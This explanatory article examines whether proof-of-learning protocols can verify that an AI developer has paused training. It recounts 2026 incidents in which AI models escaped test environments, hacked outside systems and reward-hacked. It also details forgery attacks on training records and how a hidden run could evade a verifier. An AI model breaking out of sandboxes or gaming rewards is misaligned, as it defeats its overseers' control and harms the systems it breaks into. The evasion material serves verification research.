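# Proof-of-learning and the problem of proving that no AI training took place

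## What a developer claims when it says training has stopped

Proof-of-learning is a protocol that lets an AI developer show it did the computation behind a model. The developer hands over a record of the training, and a checker repeats selected steps of it. A developer that says it has stopped training has to show instead that no training took place outside its own account, and a run that never happened leaves no record to hand over. The problem became practical in 2026, when OpenAI and Anthropic each stopped some of their training after their models had broken into other organisations' computers. In *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), Anthropic wrote that it wants the industry to adopt a "lawful, verifiable, effective mechanism" for slowing down together.

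### Training and inference

The model behind a product like ChatGPT is a very large collection of numbers called weights. OpenAI describes them in The Decoder's *OpenAI prepares its AI safety infrastructure for advanced AI* as "sequences of numbers stored in a file or series of files". Training changes the weights, while inference uses them unchanged to produce outputs.

Training is a loop. The chips run a batch of data through the model and compute a loss, a number that is high when the outputs are bad. They then compute the gradient of the loss, which gives for every weight the direction and strength with which a small change would move the loss, and they shift each weight a little in the direction that lowers it:

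$$w_{t+1} = w_t - \eta \, \nabla L(w_t, b_t)$$

Here $w_t$ is the weights after $t$ steps, $b_t$ is the batch, $L$ is the loss and $\eta$ is the step size. (Real training software also keeps running averages of past gradients, but the loop has the same structure.) A large run repeats this loop many times across thousands of chips, and the developer occasionally saves a checkpoint, which is a copy of the current weights.

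Checkpoints let a developer return to an earlier version of a model. In February 2026, Anthropic saw signs that its model Mythos Preview was learning to collect rewards without doing the tasks, so it threw away three days of training and resumed from a checkpoint saved before the behaviour appeared. The discarded training still took place on real chips, although the finished model does not derive from it.

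Developers run the training loop in several stages. In pre-training, the model learns to predict the next piece of text in an enormous collection of documents. Fine-tuning continues the training on a smaller, chosen dataset, such as good answers to questions. In reinforcement learning (RL), the model learns by trial and error to maximise a reward (Fortune, 2026). It works in an environment, which consists of a task, the software the model may use and a way of scoring the result. Each attempt at the task is called a rollout, and the loop adjusts the weights to make high-scoring rollouts more likely.

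Producing a rollout is inference, so a chip does much the same work when it generates rollouts as when it answers a customer. The difference is whether the developer then sends the output to the customer or uses it for training. This makes the claim "we stopped training but kept running our models" harder to check than it sounds.

### What OpenAI and Anthropic stopped in 2026

In July 2026 OpenAI's models broke out of a test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI first restricted inference by pausing all frontier model runs in its research clusters that could execute code or use tools that might reach the internet. It described this on 18 August in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), along with a two-week pause in RL training on its "latest models intended for deployment". Its largest planned RL run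 stayed on hold longer.

During the pause, OpenAI continued smaller training runs and evaluations, some other research, and its work on customer products, according to Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026). In *Path to Astra* (2026), a 1 September post about the model it was preparing to release, OpenAI wrote that it had restarted the large run on 28 August and was still holding back some smaller experimental runs. The evidence available to outsiders was the company's posts and a briefing for reporters, which Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) covered.

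Anthropic's pause was narrower. After its own models had gained unauthorised access to real systems during security tests, Anthropic paused "higher-risk" RL environments on pre-release models for several weeks. It also paused outside cybersecurity evaluations of these models and, briefly, its internal ones. Its account does not list pre-training among the work it paused. Most of the RL had resumed by 31 August, when Anthropic published the account. Some environments were still waiting for a manual review and others for a new version of an automatic detector of escape attempts, and Anthropic gave no date for either. The evidence was again a company post. Anthropic was planning an independent review with METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, but the review would cover the break-ins, not the pause.

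OpenAI's September pause was the broadest of the three. The company halted training and evaluation of its most capable models after an internal research model exploited a misconfiguration to get limited internet access, according to NDTV's *OpenAI Resumes Training AI Models Without Internet After Cyber Incidents*. The Los Angeles Times' *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed U.S. government sites* (2026) quotes a statement in which the company promised to resume "only when we are confident that we have additional safeguards".

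OpenAI ended that pause on 1 October, when it restarted RL training of its frontier models and what it called their "internal inference", according to its statement in The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*. The word "internal" suggests that customers could use the released models throughout. The public heard of the restart on 23 October, the date in The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026), so for three weeks anyone relying on the September announcement would have thought the pause was still on. By then METR and Redwood Research, a second safety group, had reported on weaknesses in OpenAI's internal systems but had not verified the company's repairs. OpenAI did not sign agreements for outside assessors to work inside the company until 16 November, according to thezvi's *OpenAI Somewhat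 Embeds Good Evaluators*.

The LessWrong commentary *Anthropic has some alignment problems* rightly points out that the August pauses were partial, and that each company stopped only the parts of its pipeline it could not trust. Both companies were fairly open about this. Anthropic released a new model, Fable 5.1, in the same weeks, which the commentary attributes to training that had finished some time before. That is plausible, since the gap between the end of training and a launch can be long. A release during a pause therefore proves little about whether training has stopped. A hidden run also need not lead to a release while the pause lasts.

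### A sentence with four blanks

"OpenAI has paused training" is roughly how the news reached most people, and nobody could check that sentence, because it does not settle what would count as breaking it. A checkable version looks like this:

> Between [dates], on [chips], the developer ran no training of [kinds] above [size].

None of the three announcements fills all four blanks. They come closest to specifying the kinds of training, but their wording depends on the company's intentions or judgement. Whether a model is "intended for deployment" depends on the developer's plans, which don't change the arithmetic on the chips. The phrase also excludes research models that nobody plans to release, and the model that got onto the internet in September was a research model. "Higher-risk" depends on how Anthropic sorts its environments, and "most capable" on where OpenAI draws a line. An outside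 checker needs a description of the computation itself, such as "any update to the weights of any model with more than ten billion weights" or "any update to weights that descend from this checkpoint".

The companies described size only as "largest planned" and "smaller-scale", with no figures. A usable limit is a number of arithmetic operations or chip-hours (one chip-hour is one AI chip available for one hour). The limit also has to cover all the training that produced a set of weights, including earlier runs. Otherwise a developer could split a forbidden run into ten permitted ones, each starting from the previous run's final checkpoint.

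None of the three announcements identifies the chips. Large developers both own and rent computing capacity, so "our chips" could mean the ones in the company's buildings, the ones it pays for, or every chip anywhere that works on its models. A checker can list the chips in the company's buildings fairly easily, but the public presumably cares about every chip that works on the company's models.

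Press accounts disagree about the dates of the September pause. The Tribune reports that it lasted 11 days, which puts the start at 20 September. The Los Angeles Times reports that OpenAI made the decision on Friday 25 September, hours after disclosing that its agents had behaved unexpectedly on US government websites. Perhaps OpenAI stopped some work on the 20th and widened or announced the stop on the 25th. The company said the August pause lasted two weeks but gave no start or end date. A checker who wants to compare a checkpoint from before the pause with the weights on the machines afterwards needs the hour as well as the date.

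### One run, and no other run

The developer is the prover, the party that makes a claim about its computing. The verifier, which might be a government, an international inspectorate or a rival company that has agreed to the same pause, checks that claim.

A developer who claims that a training run happened can support the claim with a record of the checkpoints, the order of the data and the settings. The later stages of training offer more to examine. Apollo Research, an AI evaluation organisation that argues for outside assessment of training runs, lists intermediate checkpoints, rollouts, RL environments, reward signals and fine-tuning datasets.

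A hash commitment lets the verifier check that the prover did not alter these files after learning which parts would be inspected. A hash function turns a file of any length into a short fingerprint, 256 bits in the common SHA-256 standard. Changing a single bit of the file gives a completely different fingerprint, and nobody knows a practical way to find two files with the same one. The prover publishes the fingerprint first and hands over the file later. The verifier then recomputes the fingerprint from the file and checks that it matches the published one.

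A match shows that the prover had exactly this file on the day it published the fingerprint. It does not show that the contents are true, and it provides no evidence about files the prover never fingerprinted. A developer could publish honest fingerprints for every checkpoint of one run while carrying out another run in a different building and publishing none for it.

A developer that says it has paused training is claiming that no other run happened on any listed chip at any moment between the dates. A single counterexample would refute that claim, but no single document can establish it, whereas one good example is enough to prove that a particular run happened.

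Inspectors of nuclear material have long distinguished between correct and complete declarations. A declaration is correct if what it declares is true, and complete if it omits nothing that had to be declared. (Cryptographers use "completeness" to mean that an honest prover can always convince the verifier.) Let $D$ be the set of training runs within the scope of the pause that the developer declares, and $R$ the set of such runs that really took place. The declaration is correct if $D \subseteq R$ and complete if $R \subseteq D$. A developer that claims a full pause declares no runs, so $D$ is empty and the declaration is automatically correct. A verifier therefore has to check completeness, which means checking whether $R$ is empty too.

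A paused developer also declares the work that the pause permits, such as answering customers or running evaluations, and a verifier can check whether those declarations are correct. If the list of chips is complete and the verifier can confirm that declared work filled every chip's hours, no capacity is left for an undeclared run. Checking many positive claims can then establish the negative claim that no training took place. Both conditions are hard to meet.

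A declaration can also be incomplete without anybody lying. In the spring of 2026, Anthropic found that a fraction of its runs had accidentally trained on the model's chain of thought (its written-out reasoning), which the company works hard to avoid. It traced the error to several misconfigurations. OpenAI acknowledged that before August its monitoring had not covered all the inference and training runs in which models used tools. If developers can be wrong about what their authorised runs are doing, an executive's statement that nothing else is running is weaker evidence than it appears, even if the verifier trusts that the executive is sincere.

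### A fleet of 100,000 chips

For example, a developer with 100,000 H100-class chips (chips about as fast as Nvidia's H100, a data-centre chip introduced in 2022) might pause all training for 90 days while still serving its existing models to customers. It would then claim that between day 0 and day 90, on these chips and any others it owns or rents, it ran no pre-training, fine-tuning or reinforcement learning that used more than $S$ chip-hours in total.

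The fleet offers

$$100{,}000 \times 24 \times 90 = 216 \text{ million chip-hours.}$$

An H100 performs at most about $10^{15}$ operations a second in the 16-bit arithmetic common in training. If a training run achieves 40% of that, a reasonable working assumption, each chip performs about $1.4 \times 10^{18}$ operations an hour, and the whole fleet performs about $3 \times 10^{26}$ over 90 days.

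Even one per cent of this total is a large amount of computing, at 2.16 million chip-hours or about $3 \times 10^{24}$ operations. The developer could use that much by diverting 1,000 chips for the full 90 days, or the entire fleet for a little under 22 hours. If accounts of when the pause began differed by five days, as they did in the reports on OpenAI's September pause, the difference would come to 12 million chip-hours, more than 5% of the total.

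The case is difficult because the developer is still serving customers. If it had switched everything off, a verifier could look for machines that draw power. Here most of the machines may be busy for legitimate reasons, with a load that rises and falls with demand. The legitimate work also includes monitoring and evaluations. OpenAI estimated that its new monitoring uses roughly 20% as much compute as the inference it monitors, and a developer that pauses for safety reasons will probably run more evaluations than usual. The verifier has to rule out a training run of size $S$ anywhere in those 216 million chip-hours, and the smaller $S$ is, the more easily ordinary work could hide it.

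## How proof-of-learning checks a declared training run

A pause rarely stops all training. OpenAI kept smaller runs going in August 2026, and a verifier would want to know whether they were what the company declared. In *Proof-of-Learning*, Jia, Yaghini and colleagues (2021) proposed a protocol for checking a declared run, though they designed it for two other purposes. The first was to settle who owns a model. A company that trained the model can produce the history of its training, while a thief who copied the finished weights does not have it. The second was to check outsourced training, where a developer hands part of a run to machines it does not control and wants to know that their owners did the work instead of sending back made-up numbers.

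The threat model, which is the list of things a cheat can and cannot do, reflects the stolen-model case. The cheat (a "spoofer") has the final weights, the architecture, the training settings and the training data, and may alter the data. The spoofer does not know the random choices the honest trainer made, such as the starting weights and the order of the batches. Somebody who redoes the whole training at full price can always produce a good record, and Jia and colleagues do not count that as cheating. A forgery succeeds only if it passes the check and costs less than honest training. On average, then, the costs should satisfy

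$$C_{\text{verify}} \le C_{\text{train}} \le C_{\text{forge}}$$

### The record and the check

During the run, the prover stores:

- a checkpoint every $k$ steps
- for every step, the indices of the data items in the batch
- a hash of those items, which Jia and colleagues call a signature
- the settings, such as the step size and the rule for updating the weights

The prover encrypts the record so that only the verifier can read it, signs it and publishes it with a timestamp. This prevents anyone from later copying the record and claiming to have trained the model first. The prover can keep the data private until the verifier asks for a particular batch. It cannot invent a convenient batch at that point because it has already published hashes of the data.

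The verifier first checks the starting weights, which for a new model are normally random numbers drawn from one of a few well-known distributions. Jia and colleagues apply a Kolmogorov-Smirnov test to each layer of the model. The test finds the largest gap between the distribution of the actual weights and the expected one, and the verifier rejects the record if chance would produce a gap that large less than 1% of the time. A small image classifier failed the test after seven training steps on average and a larger one after a single step, when both were barely better than guessing. A thief therefore cannot train a stolen model a little further and pass off the stolen weights as a random start. If a run did start from an existing model, the prover must also supply a record for that model, and so on back to a random start.

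Next the verifier measures how far the weights moved between neighbouring checkpoints and picks the $Q$ largest movements in each epoch (one pass through the training data). For each of them, the verifier loads the earlier checkpoint $w_t$, repeats the $k$ recorded steps with the recorded data and settings, and arrives at its own version of the next checkpoint, $w'_{t+k}$. It accepts the interval if

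$$d(w'_{t+k},\, w_{t+k}) \le \delta$$

where $d$ is a distance between two sets of weights (the ordinary Euclidean distance, for instance) and $\delta$ is a tolerance that the verifier sets beforehand. The record passes only if every selected interval does.

Jia and colleagues chose to check the largest movements instead of random steps because of a specific forgery. A thief could join two honest records, one of a fresh model in early training and one of the stolen model in late training. Every step would be genuine except the jump between the two records. In their experiments, which had 390 steps per epoch, a verifier who repeated as many random steps as there were epochs would have had a 1 in 390 chance of hitting the jump. But the jump is far larger than any real training step, so a verifier who checks the largest movement in each epoch finds it.

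Jia and colleagues also tried to run training backwards from the final weights. Each backward step needs at least one gradient computation, the same as a forward step, and in their tests it needed at least ten times as many. The "starting weights" they reached this way failed the randomness test by a wide margin. They conjectured, but could not prove, that running training backwards always takes at least as much computation as training.

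The check can require a lot of computation from the verifier. If an epoch has 390 steps and the trainer saves a checkpoint every 100 steps, checking one interval per epoch means repeating about a quarter of the run. Saving only one checkpoint per epoch takes less storage, but the verifier then has to repeat the whole run.

### Why the verifier has to accept near misses

The verifier's result almost never equals the recorded one. Computers store a limited number of digits and round after each operation, so the sum of three numbers can depend on the order in which a chip adds them. *Optimistic Verifiable Training by Controlling Hardware Nondeterminism* (Srivastava, Arora and Boneh, 2024) gives an example in which adding 10.02, about 13.16 and 0.2 in a different order changes the last bit of the sum, even after rounding to 16 bits. AI chips split long sums among thousands of parallel threads,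 different types of chip split them differently, and small delays in memory can change the order even on a single chip. The difference then affects the next gradient and those after it.

Jia and colleagues measured how far these differences grow. They trained ResNet-20, an image classifier with about 270,000 weights, on CIFAR-10, and ResNet-50, with about 23 million, on CIFAR-100. Both datasets contain 50,000 small training images, and each run took 200 epochs, or 78,000 steps. They compared the errors with $d_{\text{ref}}$, the distance between two models that start from different random weights and train separately on the same data. Repeating one step of the ResNet-20 run gave an error of about 0.1% of $d_{\text{ref}}$. Repeating the whole run, with the same starting weights and the same batches in the same order, gave an error of 96%, so the repeated model was almost as far from the original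 as a separately trained model would have been.

Training software has a deterministic mode that removes some of the randomness. It cut the error for the whole ResNet-20 run to 57%, but it slowed training considerably and lowered accuracy by more than a percentage point. It did not reduce the error for ResNet-50.

The verifier therefore has to work on short intervals, with a tolerance that satisfies

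$$\max_t\, d(w'_{t+k},\, w_{t+k}) < \delta < d_{\text{ref}}$$

so that every honest interval passes and an unrelated model fails. On these datasets there was room between the two limits even with only one checkpoint per epoch. A tight tolerance is risky for honest provers, though, because the record has to pass every check. If an honest interval passes 99.9% of the time, a record with 200 selected intervals passes only 82% of the time. A verifier who loosens the tolerance to avoid such false alarms gives spoofers more room.

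### The cost for a trillion weights

Consider a run of 100,000 steps on a model with a trillion weights, with a checkpoint every 100 steps. To repeat a step, the verifier needs the running averages of past gradients as well as the weights. A common arrangement takes 2 bytes per weight for a working copy, 4 for a more precise master copy and 4 for each of two running averages, or 14 bytes in all. A checkpoint then takes 14 terabytes, and the 1,000 checkpoints take

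$$10^{12} \times 14 \text{ bytes} \times 1{,}000 = 1.4 \times 10^{16} \text{ bytes} = 14 \text{ petabytes.}$$

This estimate assumes that the run trains every weight and that the prover does not compress anything, and it leaves out the training data. At 20 dollars per terabyte per month, a plausible cloud price, storing the record costs about 280,000 dollars a month. That is small compared with the cost of a run of this size.

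Repeating the work is the larger problem. Suppose the run occupied the whole example fleet of 100,000 chips for 90 days. Repeating one interval, a thousandth of the run, would take 216,000 chip-hours, or nine days for a verifier with 1,000 chips. The verifier couldn't use just a few chips, because a 14-terabyte checkpoint fills the memory of 175 H100s before any computation starts. Shorter intervals reduce the computation needed for each check but increase storage in the same proportion. The requirements are lower for the smaller runs that a pause might permit. For example, a thousand checkpoints of a model with ten billion weights take 140 terabytes.

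The protocol also suits large language models less well than image classifiers. They train on much of their text only once, so an "epoch" may be the entire run, and the verifier has to divide it some other way. In reinforcement learning, the prover also has to store the rollouts, and a verifier who repeats only the weight updates is trusting the rollouts without checking them.

The experiments give little guidance on how large the tolerance should be at this scale. A trillion-weight model is more than 40,000 times larger than ResNet-50, which fits on a single chip. A verifier with 1,000 chips would also have to divide the sums differently from a prover with 100,000, which probably adds to the noise.

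### Forged records

Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2021), in *"Adversarial Examples" for Proof-of-Learning*, attacked the protocol's central assumption. Jia and colleagues had supposed that somebody with only the final weights and the dataset could not cheaply find a series of checkpoints along with data that appears to lead from each one to the next. Zhang and colleagues found both, by exploiting the tolerance and the spoofer's freedom to alter the training images. (The alterations are invisible to the eye.)

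An honest record takes 78,000 gradient computations. By Zhang and colleagues' count, their main forgery takes 31 per forged step, so a record of 1,000 steps takes 31,000, about 40% as many as the honest one. On CIFAR-10, their forgeries passed and took less time than honest training for records of 1,000 to 4,000 steps, and a faster version extended this to 6,000. The forgeries also succeeded with ResNet-50 on CIFAR-100 and with a third network on ten classes of ImageNet, a collection of larger photographs. The outcome was the same when the spoofer had a weaker chip than the honest trainer.

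Fang, Jia and colleagues, on the original authors' side, disputed the test in *Are adversarial examples against proof-of-learning adversarial?* They noted that the reproduction errors in the attack paper, even for honest records, were about ten times smaller than in the original paper. They could reproduce errors that small only by creating and checking a record on the same machine, which a real spoofer could not count on. They also objected that Zhang and colleagues had let the spoofer choose the checkpoint interval, which the verifier should set. With a checkpoint every 10 steps instead of every 100, the attack failed on CIFAR-100. They recommended that the prover publish hashes of the training data and keep the data itself away from spoofers.

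These objections seem fair, but the shorter interval is expensive. In the trillion-weight example it raises the storage from 14 petabytes to 140.

Much of the same group then found more serious flaws in the protocol than Zhang and colleagues had. *Proof-of-Learning is Currently More Broken Than You Think* (Fang, Jia and colleagues, 2022) presented two forgeries that do not depend on a careless verifier. One exploits the fixed tolerance $\delta$. If the movements in a forged record are tiny compared with $\delta$, the verifier's repetition lands within the tolerance whether or not any training took place. This forgery passed on both datasets even when the verifier repeated every interval. It does not need the real training data, so keeping the data secret would not have stopped it.

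The forgery also took very little compute. Fang and colleagues measure compute in forward passes, each of which runs the model once on a batch without computing a gradient. An honest training step takes the equivalent of about three forward passes, so an interval of 100 steps takes about 300. Forging the whole interval takes at most one.

The other forgery exploits the selection rule. A spoofer who knows that the verifier will check only the five largest movements in each epoch can make those five genuine and fake the rest. Jia and colleagues anticipated this and suggested adding some random checks, which work well against a record that is mostly fake. If 90% of the intervals are false, five random checks miss all of them only once in 100,000 attempts. But if only one interval in 1,000 is false, ten random checks find it about 1% of the time. A verifier therefore needs both random checks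 and checks of the largest movements, and a careful spoofer will look for a forgery that passes both.

Both weaknesses have partial repairs. For the tolerance, Fang and colleagues propose a limit that shrinks with the size of the movement:

$$\|g - g'\| < \min(\|g\|, \|g'\|)$$

Here $g$ is the recorded movement and $g'$ is the verifier's repetition of it. This rule stopped every attack they knew of, but they conclude that nobody can currently prove the protocol secure, because a proof would require answering open questions in optimisation theory.

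Fang and colleagues prove that each training step has a smallest tolerance that accepts a given share of honest repetitions. Calculating it would require a precise model of how hardware noise affects training, and no such model exists. Justifying partial checking would require selecting a few updates whose validity guarantees that all the others are valid, and researchers do not know which updates have that property.

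The most fundamental open question is how much a spoofer gains from knowing the final weights. In a simple (convex) problem, the loss has a single lowest point, and all training runs that finish end there. The loss of a neural network has many low points, with many routes to each. A proof of security would have to show that knowing one of these points does not reduce the computation needed to find a valid route to it, which nobody has proved or disproved.

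This kind of forgery, which uses a genuine training path that ends at the stolen weights, looks hard in practice. Fang and colleagues tested a newly initialized model and one trained for 200 epochs, checking every image in the training set to see whether a training step on it would bring the weights closer to the stolen ones, and none did. They believe no method that takes little compute exists at present, but warn that advances in learning theory could produce one.

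### Making the repetition exact

The tolerance could be zero if the verifier's repetition matched the original bit for bit. Srivastava and colleagues achieved this across three types of Nvidia chip. The trainer and verifier both compute in 64-bit arithmetic and round intermediate results to 32 bits. Most of the noise is in the last digits, so rounding usually removes it. Occasionally, two chips produce results on either side of a rounding boundary, such as 2.4999 and 2.5001 when rounding to whole numbers, and so round in opposite directions. The trainer therefore logs its rounding direction for values close to a boundary, and the verifier copies it.

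Identical weights have identical hashes, so the two parties can compare hashes instead of checkpoints. They arrange the hashes in a Merkle tree, where each entry is the hash of the entries below it, up to a single hash at the top. The auditor repeats the whole run and compares the top hash with the trainer's. If they differ, the two parties work their way down the tree to the first checkpoint on which they disagree, which takes about ten comparisons for 1,000 checkpoints. A judge then has to repeat only the training between that checkpoint and the one before it. The scheme's designers estimate that proof-of-learning would need more than 140 times as much storage as their method if it compared weights at every step to keep its errors low.

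The scheme is "optimistic" because an audit happens only when a client suspects something. An audit takes as much compute as the training, which for the example fleet would be another 216 million chip-hours. A verifier could repeat only a sample of intervals, but would then again miss false intervals outside the sample.

Srivastava and colleagues trained ResNet-50 and fine-tuned GPT-2, a language model with 117 million weights. A model with a trillion weights would be over 8,000 times larger. Precision is another obstacle, because an H100's peak speed in 64-bit arithmetic is about a fifteenth of its peak speed in 16-bit. A developer that trains in 16-bit would have to accept a severe slowdown or adapt the method to lower precision.

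Srivastava and colleagues took this search procedure from research on blockchains, and it comes with penalties. The judge can punish a trainer for a false step or an auditor for a false alarm. Incentive-based schemes rely on such penalties to make forgery unprofitable, even where it remains technically possible. Suppose a spoofer saves an amount $C$ by faking a run, an audit catches the fake with probability $p$, and the spoofer then loses the saving and pays a fine $F$. Faking loses money on average if

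$$pF > (1-p)\,C.$$

With a 10% chance of an audit, the fine has to exceed nine times the saving. That may work for a contractor tempted to skimp on a million-dollar job. It is much less convincing for a developer who hopes to overtake its competitors, because nobody can reliably estimate $C$ and a large enough fine might be impossible to collect.

### Checking a record without its data

Chang, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Understanding and Enhancing Security of Proof-of-Training for DNN Model Ownership Verification*, wanted to end the cycle in which researchers propose a check on intuition and others soon break it. (They broke one more themselves, a scheme that looked only at statistics of the checkpoints.) They built a formal model of forgeries and divided the serious ones into those that manipulate the training algorithm and those that fabricate the data. For a manipulated algorithm,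 they prove that the forged checkpoints depend less on the training data than honest checkpoints do:

$$I(\text{data};\, \text{checkpoints})_{\text{honest}} > I(\text{data};\, \text{checkpoints})_{\text{forged}}$$

The quantity $I$ is mutual information, which measures how much one thing reveals about another. Honest training leaves traces of the data in the weights, and the verifier can look for them. It constructs synthetic data that would move the weights along a path similar to the recorded one, trains several new models on that data, and tests them on real examples. Synthetic data from an honest record should produce better models than synthetic data from a forged one. The verifier does not need the private training data at all. (Proof-of-training-data, a related protocol, uses the data to test whether each checkpoint fits what the model has supposedly just seen.)

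In Chang and colleagues' experiments on classical networks and datasets, the method resisted the forgeries that had broken earlier schemes, and it did better as models and datasets grew. When several parties claim the same model, the verifier names as owner the one whose record leads to the highest accuracy. This comparison suits an ownership dispute, but an inspector checking a single developer has no rival record to compare and would need some other way to decide what accuracy is high enough.

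### Zero-knowledge proofs of training

A cryptographic proof would let the verifier check a training run without repeating any of it and without allowing a tolerance. The prover publishes hash commitments to the data, the starting weights and the final weights. It then computes a proof that the declared training program turns those inputs into those final weights. If the proof is zero-knowledge, the verifier learns nothing else about the data or the weights. Checking the proof takes far less work than training, and under standard cryptographic assumptions a prover has practically no chance of producing a valid proof of a false claim.

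The extra computation falls on the prover, who has to express every addition, multiplication and rounding in a form the proof system can handle. Zhang and colleagues considered such proofs as a defence against their own attack, and judged that they would work but that the overhead would be overwhelming. Figures that Srivastava and colleagues collected in 2024 support that judgment about the overhead. A 2021 system took more than eight minutes to prove that a model had processed 20 images, without any training. A 2024 system needed 22 minutes to prove one training step on 16 images for VGG-11, an image classifier with around ten million weights in its usual CIFAR-10 version. Many other proof systems for training had handled only much simpler models, such as logistic regression.

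At 22 minutes a step, proving a run of 78,000 steps would take more than three years, even with batches an eighth of the size that Jia and colleagues used. One such VGG-11 step takes roughly 15 billion arithmetic operations, so the system proved about 11 million operations a second. An H100 at 40% of its peak performs about $4 \times 10^{14}$ operations a second. A system a thousand times faster than the one from 2024 would still be tens of thousands of times slower than the H100. The prover could do less work by proving only a sample of steps, which the verifier would pick after the prover had committed to the whole record, but false steps outside the sample would then go undetected.

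## Why a valid record cannot rule out an unrecorded run

Even if researchers fixed every weakness in proof-of-learning, so that forging a training record always took at least as much computation as training, a verifier would still lack the evidence it needs to confirm a pause, because a developer that trains in secret has no reason to forge a record.

Jia and colleagues list four ways to cheat their protocol. A spoofer can try to reconstruct the original record exactly, build a different valid record for the same weights, build an invalid record that passes anyway, or modify the stolen model slightly and make a record for the modified version. In all four, the spoofer gives the verifier a record for a particular set of weights, whereas a developer that breaks a pause would want to keep the verifier from learning that the weights exist.

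| | Ownership cheat | Secret trainer |
| --- | --- | --- |
| What the cheat wants the verifier to believe | It trained a particular model | It trained nothing during the pause |
| What the verifier starts from | The disputed weights | No weights and no file |
| What the cheat must produce | A record that leads to those weights and passes the check | Only the honest records of its permitted work |
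| What it costs to deceive the verifier | The computation for the forgery, ideally at least as much as training | Nothing on top of the hidden run |
| Who holds the evidence of what happened | The real owner, who wants to show it | The cheat, who wants to hide it |

Making a training record more expensive to forge does not deter a secret trainer, because the trainer wants the trained model and is willing to pay for real training.

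In an ownership dispute, a missing record counts against the party that cannot produce it. During a pause, however, the verifier expects no record of forbidden training, because an honest developer has none.

### The argument in full

Proof-of-learning supports a claim that something exists. For a given set of weights $w$, there is a record $\rho$ that passes the check:

$$\exists \rho:\ \text{valid}(\rho, w)$$

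A pause is a claim about every computation $c$ on the developer's chips between two dates. If $F$ is the set of forbidden training runs, the claim is

$$\forall c:\ c \notin F$$

No number of claims of the first kind adds up to the second without some further fact, and the submitted records cannot supply it.

Let $X$ be everything the developer's chips did during the pause, and $R(X)$ all the records the developer submits. Choose an $X$ in which the developer kept its promise and every record passes. Now let $X'$ be the same as $X$, except that some chips that were idle in $X$ carried out one extra training run $h$, which no record mentions:

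$$X' = X \cup \{h\}, \qquad R(X') = R(X)$$

The verifier's test $T$ takes the records as its input, perhaps along with some random choices about which steps to repeat. The input is the same in both situations, so the chance of each verdict is the same too:

$$\Pr[T \text{ flags } X'] = \Pr[T \text{ flags } X]$$

The left side is the test's detection rate for this violation, and the right side is its false-alarm rate. A test that never flags an honest developer therefore never detects this violation. If it flags 5% of honest developers, it also flags 5% of those with a hidden run, which the verifier could match by choosing developers at random.

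The argument does not depend on how $T$ works. The verifier could repeat every step of every record with zero tolerance, or demand a zero-knowledge proof for each run. A cryptographic proof prevents a false statement from passing, but every statement submitted in $X'$ is true. The only false statement is "and we ran nothing else", which is not part of any record. The verifier could ask for a proof of that too, but a proof system works on committed inputs, and the developer decides what to commit to.

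Asking the developer questions doesn't help either if it answers them from its files. In $X'$ the developer has every checkpoint, batch and setting it has in $X$, so it can give the same answers.

The argument holds only if the hidden run left the declared work undisturbed. If declared work had filled every chip, the extra run would have displaced some of it, and the records might show a gap. The records might also differ if the developer let customers use the hidden model and had to log its answers. A careful developer would avoid both by using spare chips and keeping the model out of its products.

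### A copy of the frozen model

Suppose the developer with 100,000 H100-class chips freezes a model with a trillion weights on day 0. It gives the verifier the complete training record and publishes a hash of the final weights. Then it copies the weights, which take up 2 terabytes at 2 bytes each, to 1,000 of its chips and trains the copy until day 90.

The copy receives 2.16 million chip-hours of training, or about $3 \times 10^{24}$ operations. A common rule of thumb is that training takes six operations per weight for each token (a word or piece of a word), so this is enough for

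$$\frac{3 \times 10^{24}}{6 \times 10^{12}} = 5 \times 10^{11} \text{ tokens.}$$

Half a trillion tokens is a great deal of further training. By the end, the copy could be a noticeably different model.

On day 90 the verifier checks the evidence. The training record of the frozen model still passes, because it describes events before day 0. The hash of the frozen weights still matches, because copying a file does not alter the original. If the pause allowed some small runs, their records pass too, because the developer carried them out honestly. The logs of customer conversations come from the frozen model running on the other chips. The developer can say the 1,000 chips were spares or waiting for repairs, which is believable for 1% of a large fleet.

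Even if the verifier spent hundreds of millions of chip-hours repeating the frozen model's entire training, it would still learn nothing about the copy.

### Demanding more records

Requiring a training record for every released model would stop the developer from openly selling the copy, but the developer could keep it on a disk until the pause is over. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) includes a somewhat broader rule that any model used for large-scale inference must have a declared training history. If the verifier can see which models the chips are running, this would also cover heavy use inside the company, but not a model that only a few researchers test.

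A developer could also publish more hash commitments, which several recent systems rely on. In *OVIG* (2026), a provider accepts a training task and publishes hashes covering its checkpoints when it finishes. Auditors then choose which intervals to inspect, and the provider can no longer swap the checkpoints at the ends of those intervals. This prevents cheating on the accepted task, but the hashes do not cover a second run on the provider's other machines.

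*AIBoMGen* (2026) has the training platform, rather than the developer, produce the evidence. An engineer submits a model, a dataset and settings, and the platform runs the job and produces a signed record of its inputs and outputs. The engineer cannot easily misreport a job that went through the platform, but can run another job elsewhere. The record would be much more informative if every chip accepted jobs only through such a platform, but the improvement would come from the control over the chips.

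The designers of such schemes often acknowledge this limit. *Protecting the integrity of the training procedure of neural networks* (2020), an early proposal to hash the data and the training steps, states that the method guarantees only that the developer used the data it provided. *Unlearning at Scale* (2025) notes that hashes reveal a later change to a file if the recorded hash is trustworthy, but that a malicious operator who controls both the file and its recorded hash can replace them together. In the example, the verifier therefore has to keep its own copy of the hash from day 0.

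Even if the developer gave the verifier a hash of every file in its storage, the verifier could not identify an unrecorded model from the hashes alone. The trained copy would have an entirely new hash, so it would look like any other unknown file. The developer could call it a backup or an encrypted customer archive, or leave it off the list.

Timestamps have a similar weakness. Once the pause is over, the developer may want to use the copy openly. The developer has a genuine series of checkpoints from 90 days of training, but they contain no reliable date. The whole fleet could have done the same training in under 22 hours, so the developer can publish the hashes on day 92 and claim that the run took place after the pause ended. Each step passes when the verifier repeats it. The timestamp shows that the files existed by day 92, but they may have existed for weeks before that.

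A verifier can make training records harder to misdate. *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data* (Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud, 2023) describes a way for a developer to commit in advance to the random seed used in training, which is the number from which software generates its "random" choices, such as the order of the data. Suppose the verifier announced an unpredictable number on day 90 and required every later run to derive its seed from it. The developer could not have used that number on day 40, so checkpoints from that day would not match the data order the new seed produces. To obtain a valid record, the developer would have to train again or find a forgery.

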